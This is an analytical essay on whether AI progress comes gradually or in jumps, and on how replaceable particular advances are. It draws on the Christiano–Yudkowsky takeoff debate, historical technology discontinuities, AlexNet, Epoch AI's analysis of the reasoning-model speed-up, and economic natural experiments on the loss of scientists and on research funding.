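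Finally, people may have picked the measure because it was smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a chart of British GDP on which the Industrial Revolution disappears into a smooth exponential curve, even though the steam engine clearly made a difference. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in the energy an explosive releases per kilogram, but perhaps no improvement in the energy it releases per dollar. In the comments on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, one reader objects to making the suddenness of nuclear weapons vanish by choosing a convenient metric and time window. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to people who choose a metric because it shows a jump.

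### Is there always a slightly worse version first?

In September 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive gradually or suddenly. Christiano had helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, and Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021) is mostly about the future, but both men relied on general theories of how big advances happen.

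Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is still worth having, somebody will build it first. A big advance should therefore follow a series of smaller ones, and the last step should be modest. He makes an exception for neglected problems. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, got far ahead because a large lab had entered a field led by individual programmers. Even so, he put the jump at only a few years. Once an industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars, he argued, the easy gains are gone and it is hard for anyone to pull ahead.

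Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version usually exists but denied that its effect is only slightly smaller. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was almost useless an hour before it started a self-sustaining reaction, even though it was almost finished. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.999 further splits on average, but it grows at 1.001. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. Christiano answered that evolution, unlike engineers, had not been selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability.

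Yudkowsky's other argument bears more directly on replaceability. He thought that major advances often come from areas with too little investment to guarantee that two groups are trying the same thing. In 2015, many companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building anything like AlphaGo. An industry can attract heavy investment even though only one group is pursuing the idea that turns out to matter.

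The answer probably varies from case to case. The narrow gap between the two best models of June 2026 is what Christiano would expect of a crowded industry. But his argument is about the size of each step, not whether someone else would have taken it. If only one lab is pursuing an approach, its progress may be perfectly smooth and yet stop without that lab. Smooth trends since 2021 don't settle the wider dispute either, because both men expected near-term trends to continue and struggled to find anything to bet on.

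They also discussed the transformer, the design published by Google researchers in 2017 that underlies nearly all of today's language models. Christiano had asked whether graphs of a model's error against its size would look unusual once somebody found the key to general intelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether transformers had made those graphs jump. "Not really," said Christiano, who admitted that he had only one graph in mind and was partly guessing about the rest. He thought transformers had helped significantly, but not hugely compared with the gains labs were getting from larger models. They had also appeared before people started testing the tasks on which they help most, he said. Yudkowsky said this was compatible with his view, because a decisive technology might make little difference to existing tasks at first but scale much faster on tasks that few people yet cared about. Ten days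 later, Christiano concluded from the original paper's translation results that transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100, and he counted that against his own theory. A later recalculation gave a range from no reduction to a factor of more than 300.

Yudkowsky's suggestion fits the transformer quite well if the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues. Such an invention barely moves the trendline when it appears. Its main effect comes years later, when it keeps the line straight at a scale where the older design would have fallen behind. The line may not bend at either date. The size of the effect depends on what researchers would have found instead, and by 2017 they were already adding attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to the older networks.

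### Jumps in the history of technology

Both sides in such arguments can pick examples that suit them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for jumps more systematically. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (actual level − expected level) / earlier progress per year.

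Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, so it should now be at 610. If a new invention raises it to 800, the extra 190 equals 95 years of progress at the old rate. For trends that grew exponentially, the researchers extrapolated an exponential instead of a straight line. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

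A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Many of these occurred in sparse or noisy data. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all 14.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
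| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
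| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends in which it suspected jumps, so that share is at most a loose upper bound for technology in general. Across the 38 trends, these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all progress, so most progress was gradual even in this sample.

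In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that jumps were most frequent in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, against 0.7 for other measures. People care about a ship's size, but it is not the main reason to build one. Measures closer to a product's main purpose, which probably receive more effort, tended to be smoother. This gives some support to Christiano's view.

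Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic, where a threshold turned gradual improvement into a jump. Airplanes got steadily faster after 1903 but could not compete with ships on that route until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. By 1919 they could, and they were already about four times as fast as the best liners. The change would have looked sudden to someone who followed only the Atlantic record. This is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, though someone who also followed aircraft could have predicted the jump.

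Grace also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In superconductors, the record temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump often begins a period of faster progress, and its lasting effect is greater than its initial size suggests.

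The years in the table measure how far each jump was ahead of the earlier trend, not how much sooner it happened than it otherwise would have. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of a trend set by sailing ships and steamships, but no one thinks it would otherwise have taken two thousand years to lay one. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a cable, put in his own money and kept raising more after each failure. Grace's impression from a quick reading is that his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, although the jump would have been about as big whenever it came.

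A large jump may also fail to lead to further progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. By many measures, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because it falls from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13 if one assumes that ship sizes had been following an accelerating curve.

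Conversely, some famous inventions barely changed the trends. AI Impacts found no drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten years of earlier progress when penicillin arrived. Deaths were already falling, and the previous drug, though far more unpleasant, worked about as well for patients who took it. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been an advance equal to 10 to 25 years of earlier progress, but cotton production was rising just as fast before it as after. These cases are mild evidence for the smoothness argument, but they depend on the measure. A chart of syphilis deaths leaves out the suffering the older treatment caused and the other diseases penicillin cured.

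### AlexNet

AI Impacts applied the same test to AlexNet, the program that persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to identify what was in a photograph. A program could guess five of 1,000 categories for each photograph, and was wrong if none of the five was correct. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of images, while every other team in the first three years of the contest mislabeled at least 25%. Another entry, which the Toronto team trained on extra images, mislabeled 15.3%.

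The best error rate fell 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At that pace it would have been 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error rate was 7 points lower than that, a gain equal to about three years of earlier progress. AI Impacts doubted that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. The jump equals four years of progress on a logarithmic scale and six using the reciprocal of the error rate.

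AI Impacts recorded no substantial jump because none of these estimates reaches ten years. It also found none in computer chess between 1984 and 2018. But a ten-year threshold suits pyramids and bridges better than AI, where a lead of a few months can top the rankings. Three to six years would be a very large effect for a single program, but the estimate is fragile because it rests on one year's change. If the 2011 winner had mislabeled one more image in every hundred, the first method would have given more than six years instead of three.

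As with the telegraph, the jump is not a time shift. AlexNet depended on two things that its creators had not made. One was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. They hired people to label the images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The labeling took two years and covered more than 3 million images, according to course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). The contest gave each team 1.2 million labeled pictures for training. A network with AlexNet's 60 million parameters could easily have memorized a much smaller collection without learning to recognize anything new.

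The other was the graphics chip, which companies had developed for video games and which does many simple calculations at once. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team credits "a very efficient GPU implementation" with making training faster. Training took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. The team used a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters whose settings it learns from examples. This type of network was not new. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions LeNet, a pioneering convolutional image classifier from 1998.

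AlexNet therefore came only three years after the data it needed, which by Wentworth's test suggests that others would soon have done the same. A Swiss group had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics chips. Without AlexNet, a similar network would probably have won the ImageNet contest within a few years, perhaps at the next contest. AlexNet may still have mattered by convincing other researchers sooner, but we cannot tell from the contest results how much of the later progress they would have made anyway.

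ImageNet may have been harder to replace, because somebody had to pay for years of tedious labeling before anyone knew how useful it would be. The chart of contest results cannot show ImageNet's effect, because it begins with ImageNet. If Li's team had finished three years later, the line might have had much the same shape but started three years later.

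## The speed-up of 2024 and the release of reasoning models

The speed-up of 2024 is easier to study than ImageNet because there are data from before and after it. Using models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI found that the frontier on its capabilities index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterward. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

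Between those two dates, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI taught o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to a good result. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Nearly every leading lab soon adopted the approach, so o1 is the obvious candidate for the cause of the speed-up.

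### Dating the bend

Epoch AI found the April date with a breakpoint regression, which fits a line with a single bend:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 values of τ, found the best-fitting a, b and c for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero, so Epoch compared them on two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. One favored the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the other by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on the first score and about 80% on the second. The speed-up is probably real, but this analysis did not include a smooth exponential curve, which would speed up gradually rather than at a particular date.

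The date of the break is much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The estimate uses 17 record-setting models. Nine of them are older than o1-mini, and of those nine, only GPT-4 came out between April 2022 and January 2024. Another of the nine, Gemini 1.5 Pro, seems to have the wrong date. It is listed with a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition the May version scores 127.2 and only the September 2024 version reaches 132.7. Dating a high score four months too early would make the fitted break earlier.

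Taken literally, the interval rules out o1, because it ends 24 days before OpenAI released the first version. But the regression assumes that the two lines meet at the break. An event that raises the level at once and also steepens the slope breaks that assumption, and Epoch's newer trendlines suggest that reasoning models did both. On 12 September 2024 the line for older models stood at 132.6 and was rising 6.4 points a year. The line for reasoning models started at 137.3 and rose 14.2 a year. Extended backward, the two lines meet

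(137.3 − 132.6) / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier,

in early February 2024. A method that allows bends but not jumps would therefore tend to put the break well before September even if nothing had changed until o1 came out. That makes the April date weak evidence against o1. It is no evidence for o1 either, since a gradual improvement during the spring could have produced the same date. Labs also train models months before releasing them, so the cause of a bend in April could lie in 2023.

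### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test of which kind of curve best predicts the performance of models that the analyst has not yet seen. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML a model has five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools.

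| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Jump and slope change both possible |
| Optional bend | Straight, or bent once if the data justify it | Constant before and after a break |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
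| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, recorded the errors in its predictions for later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window. To test how much the ranking depended on particular observations, it dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data where it had daily values. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

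Other curves fit better than the straight line on three of the four measures. The best fit across those three was the reasoning split, which has a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well on individual measures, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it did so abruptly.

The straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests this is because labs have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that a computer cannot check.

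The reasoning split improves on the breakpoint regression by allowing a jump and by sorting models by type instead of date. However, Epoch chose it in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise, but not against choosing the candidates with hindsight. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and long written reasoning.

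### What else could have bent the line

Non-reasoning models were improving quickly too. Their record had barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 in February 2024. By February 2025, GPT-4.5 had raised it to 137.6. That gain of 11 points in a year is not far below the 14 a year for reasoning models. Epoch's slope of 6.4 for non-reasoning models averages a flat year and a steep one. Either something besides o1 sped up in 2024, or GPT-4 had been so far ahead that rivals spent 2023 catching up without setting a much higher record.

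Some of that year's steep rise may still be due to reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its ordinary model V3 partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model R1, and other labs may have done something similar. Ordinary models from late 2024 are therefore a flawed comparison group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is a better comparison because it came before o1. It scored 130.0, which was 3.5 points above the record of four months earlier.

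Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands out even more on METR's tasks. In the data Epoch used, its time horizon was 19 minutes, while no earlier model had reached nine. o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September, and an updated Sonnet reached 30 in October. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, but o1-preview does not look like a leap on this measure. Sonnet was so good at programming that some outsiders suspected Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on code. If they were right, reinforcement learning was lifting the trend before o1, which would fit the April date. Anthropic has not published enough about the training to tell whether they were.

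*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives more direct evidence for the role of written reasoning. It reports what models can do when they must answer without writing out a chain of thought. Under that restriction, time horizons have doubled only about half as fast as METR's, and the two trends diverge after GPT-4. Redwood concludes that most gains since then have come from reasoning in words. Its tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison is rough. Ordinary models also write out their reasoning when asked, so the finding is stronger evidence for written reasoning in general than for o1's way of training it.

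Some of the newer scores come from extra computation during answering. Of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026, five were OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and the standard GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.7. That three-point difference equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A lab can make such a gain without training a better model, although reasoning training probably makes the extra computation effective.

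The scale may have exaggerated the speed-up in time horizons. METR assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human working time increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4, at 5 minutes in March 2023, and the updated Sonnet in October 2024. Their horizons would therefore have risen quickly in that period even if the underlying progress had been steady.

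That cannot explain the growth between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The horizon rose from 39 minutes to 289 over that period, doubling about every four months, at lengths where Fithian found no such shortcut. ErnestScribbler points out a possible bias in the other direction, which is that METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, those tasks would take typical people longer than METR recorded, and the true growth would be faster.

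Estimates of the size of the speed-up also vary. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. On those figures, most of the change came after o1, and progress in 2025 was around 50% faster than before. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible in 2025, and noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year for models since 2024, compared with 3.3-fold on the old estimate. Doubling is nearly twice as fast at that rate, a much bigger acceleration than Epoch's 40%.

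### Has the faster pace lasted?

The speed-up might have been temporary. At first, labs spent little on reinforcement learning compared with the initial training on text, so they could double it without adding much to their total spending. According to Epoch AI's data, training DeepSeek's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the further training that turned it into R1 took about 6 × 10^23. Doubling the further training would have added only about 15% to the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does, so progress should slow down again.

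There was no sign of this in the September 2026 data. The 13 records set over the 21 months from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 lie close to a straight line. In November, Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The trendline predicted about 168, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it and just above the 90% range for a new record. Epoch mentions that AI may now be speeding up AI research, but cautions that this is one data point.

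An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, had also seemed ahead of the trend and prompted a similar discussion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that a single model should hardly change the best estimate of a trend. He wrote that Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount in that round, which would bring later gains forward without making them larger, so the jump would fade. The slope of 14 points a year has much stronger support than any further acceleration in 2026, because it rests on many models from several labs.

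### How soon would others have built one?

Reasoning models could have caused the speed-up even if OpenAI's release made little difference, because another lab might have been about to release a similar model. The release dates of rival models put a limit on how close other labs were to doing so.

| Date | Developer and model | Weeks after o1-preview | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 0 | 136.6 |
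| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 10 | Not in the data |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 | Not in the data |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 136.2 (January version) |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 19 | 139.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 19 | Not in the data |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 141.8 |

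These gaps are the minimum delays to expect without OpenAI. Rivals would hardly have been quicker without o1's example, so the first public reasoning model would probably have come at least ten weeks later. No other lab's model passed o1-mini on the ECI until R1, which came 19 weeks after o1-mini. But GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had also passed o1-mini by the end of February 2025, so a model would probably have reached that score within about half a year even if nobody had built a reasoning model.

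It is harder to say how long rivals would have taken if they had never seen o1, but the underlying methods were already public. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that models answer better when prompted to write out their steps. Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google had a model write out solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. In February 2024, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it would later use for R1, which it had already applied to mathematics. In August 2024, a month before o1, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind reported that using more computation to answer a question could sometimes improve results more than using a much larger model. So at least two rivals, DeepSeek and Google, had been working on closely related methods before o1, as one would expect if several labs were approaching the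 same discovery independently.

Even so, rivals learned from o1 where to invest. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and explained little of the method, but it showed that o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. DeepSeek's paper on R1 credits o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. The ten-week gap also does not prove that DeepSeek had started before o1's release. The additional training was cheap, so a lab with a strong base model and a working method could have begun in September and had results to show in November. Even work done before September may not have been fully independent, because the press had been reporting on a secret OpenAI reasoning project, known as Q*, since November 2023.

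DeepSeek's paper of February 2024 is the best evidence of independent work, because it shows a rival using the right method seven months before o1. It doesn't show that DeepSeek planned to use the method on a much larger scale. The basic ideas had also been public for more than two years without any lab releasing a reasoning model, which suggests a longer delay without o1. Part of the reason may be that earlier base models were too weak to solve many hard problems, so reinforcement learning had few successes to strengthen. Overall, a delay of six months to a year seems more likely than one of several years, though this is a judgment.

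A delay in the switch to reasoning models would have cost the frontier less than its full length, because ordinary models would have gone on improving. Suppose the switch had come d years later and had then brought the same jump and the same slope. On Epoch's two lines, the frontier would have ended up behind by

(14.2 − 6.4) · d points, or (1 − 6.4/14.2) · d = 0.55d years.

A one-year delay in reasoning models would have left the frontier about six and a half months behind, and a four-month delay about two months behind. If ordinary models had instead kept gaining 11 points a year, as they did after Claude 3 Opus, the one-year delay would have left the frontier less than three months behind. Even that may be an overestimate, because a lab that started reinforcement learning a year later would have had a stronger base model and more chips, and might have closed much of the gap.

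## Natural experiments and funding shocks in the history of research

The estimate that reasoning models would have come six months to a year later without OpenAI is a judgment about what rivals would have done. Economists can sometimes do better by using a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that affects some people or groups and leaves others unaffected for comparison. Examples include the death of a leading scientist or a government's expulsion of some of its professors. Economists have used such events to estimate what single people and grants contributed to science, mostly in medicine. People also credit or blame several funding decisions for changing the course of AI, but the evidence is much thinner.

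### Differences, event studies and synthetic controls

Suppose country A's research council cuts its grants for AI and country B's does not.

| | AI papers a year before | AI papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, with cuts | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Country B, without cuts | 80 | 100 | +20 |

Country A's output rose, so someone who looked only at A might think the cuts did no harm. Difference-in-differences uses the change in B to estimate how A would have changed without the cuts:

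effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = 10 − 20 = −10 papers a year.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A and B would have changed equally without the cuts. Nobody can check this directly, and "equally" could mean by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. If A had gained 20 papers, as B did, it would have reached 120, so the cuts reduced its output by 8%. If A had grown by 25%, as B did, it would have reached 125, so the cuts reduced its output by 12%. The same choice comes up in AI, where some measures grow linearly and others exponentially.

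The method also assumes that the event does not affect the comparison group. Suppose five of B's papers came from researchers who left A when they lost their grants. Without the cuts, A would have published 115 papers and B 95. The true loss is five papers for A and none for the world, but the formula still gives ten because it counts the five papers twice, once as A's loss and again as growth that A should have matched.

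Finally, the method assumes that people did not react before the date the analyst uses. If A's researchers heard about the cuts early and left a year ahead, the "before" figure is already too low, and the cuts look less harmful than they were.

An event study makes the same comparison separately for each year before and after the event. In a simple version, the output of unit i in year t is

y = (a constant for unit i) + (a constant for year t) + βₖ + noise,

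where k is the number of years since the event, and β is zero for units the event never touched. The analyst sets β to zero in one reference year, usually the last one before the event. If the earlier values of β are also close to zero, the two groups were moving in parallel, which makes the main assumption more believable. It doesn't prove the assumption, because something else may have happened to A in the same year as the cuts. The later values reveal whether the effect grows, lasts or fades.

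When only one country or region is affected, there may be no single good comparison for it. Synthetic control builds one from a weighted average of several:

effect in year t = Y₁(t) − Σ wⱼ Yⱼ(t).

The weights w are non-negative and add up to one, and the analyst chooses them so that the weighted average matches the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. A mixture of 85% Catalonia and 15% Madrid resembled the Basque economy before the violence, and Basque output per person then fell about 10% below the mixture's. Attributing that gap to terrorism assumes that the mixture would have kept matching the Basque economy if there had been no violence. Analysts test the result by pretending that the event happened in each of the other regions in turn. If one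 of those regions shows an equally large gap, the original gap is weak evidence that the event had an effect.

### Fogel's railroads

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much railroads had contributed to American growth. A national comparison was no help, because there was no second United States without railroads. Fogel instead compared the railroad with the next best alternative. He took the farm goods that trains carried in 1890 and worked out what it would have cost to move them by river, canal and wagon, including the cost of storing goods while the canals were frozen. He called the difference the social saving:

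social saving = (cost per ton by the alternative − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried.

For agricultural goods, the loss from doing without railroads would have been less than 3% of national output. The American economy was growing by about 4% a year then, so on this measure losing the railroads would have set it back by less than a year, although many historians had thought them indispensable.

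Fogel's figure is too high in one respect, because people would have shipped less if transport had cost more. But it also leaves out much of what cheap transport made possible, such as factories in places that canals could not serve well. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included such effects on manufacturing and estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been about a quarter lower without railroads. Their estimate is almost ten times Fogel's because they allowed more of the hypothetical economy to change.

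The calculation that a one-year delay in reasoning models would have set the frontier back about six and a half months is also of Fogel's type, because it compares reasoning models with ordinary ones. It has the same weakness, since it holds the ordinary models' trendline fixed, although labs without reasoning models would have put their money and staff into something else.

### What happens when a scientist is gone

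A scientist's death is a useful natural experiment because it usually has nothing to do with how promising the scientist's field is. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who had died suddenly. They started with 248 deaths but dropped 136 that colleagues could have seen coming. They matched each coauthor with a similar researcher whose eminent collaborator was still alive, and compared the changes in the two researchers' output.

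The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. MIT News reported that the loss took several years to appear and that projects already under way did not suffer. This suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than help with carrying out the work. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Coauthors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency lost no more than others, which counts against the idea that the stars had mainly helped their coauthors through those connections.

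That is a lasting loss for the people closest to the star, but not necessarily for the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked at whole subfields, using 452 deaths between 1975 and 2003. They defined a subfield as the set of papers most similar in content to one paper from the star's last five years. For example, a 1998 *Science* paper by Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 72 closely related papers. For comparison, the economists took papers from the same journal and year by living stars of similar age, including one on hepatitis C. In all, they compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

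After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written about a ninth of the papers in these subfields, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is also consistent with no change. Within five years, the increase from other scientists had fully offset the collaborators' decline. Subfields that lost a star and those that didn't had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the main results were similar whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness.

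Outsiders filled the gap left by the star's collaborators, and perhaps did more than that. The number of their papers that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of their least cited papers did not increase. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different literature. Few of the stars had held positions from which they could block grants or publications, so Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. However, the counts leave out the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so they don't show whether anyone wrote what the star would have written.

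Looking only at their coauthors would suggest that these scientists were irreplaceable, though the evidence from their subfields might suggest that they were holding back progress. An AI lab that loses its chief scientist could likewise suffer for years with little effect on progress at the frontier. But biomedicine has hundreds of thousands of researchers in small groups that need fairly little equipment. Azoulay and his colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where a few large teams do most of the work, and frontier AI is such a field.

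*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) measured a much larger loss. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many people and others none, and Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings but spared others. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical spread in output), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

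The German departments suffered a lasting loss, but the world lost less because many of the scientists resumed their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the research fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. The fourfold difference between the effects of losing talent and losing equipment also may not apply to AI. A chemistry department in the 1940s could rebuild its laboratories within a few years, but a lab that lost a tenth of its chips today might have to wait behind its competitors to replace them.

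### What happens when money arrives

Grants are harder to study than deaths, because funders try to pick the most promising work. If a well-funded field makes rapid progress, the money may have helped, or the funder may have correctly predicted where progress would happen. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, avoided this problem by using a funding rule at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees score the applications in their area of science, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are therefore nearly equal in quality, but only those above it are funded.

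The economists looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. By chance alone, a research area should win about half of its applications in that range. If it has ten and wins seven, it has received two more grants than expected, for no scientific reason. With an average grant of $1.6 million, that is a windfall of $3.2 million. Consistent with luck, an area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after.

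An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a study of the intended disease alone would have missed them. The estimate accounts for companies cutting back their own research when the government pays for it, so the public money did not simply replace private money. More patents do not necessarily mean more cures, however. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved drug. The method measures only the value of grants near the funding cutoff, and a funder's best grant might be worth much more.

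Large programs can have effects that a short study would miss. During the Second World War, the US government's new Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth about $7.4 billion in recent prices. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared the technologies and counties that received much of this money with those that received little. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* reports that patenting in the heavily funded counties surged during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then began a long climb, so the wartime gain would have looked temporary in a study that ended in 1950. By 1970, American patenting in the supported technologies was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France.

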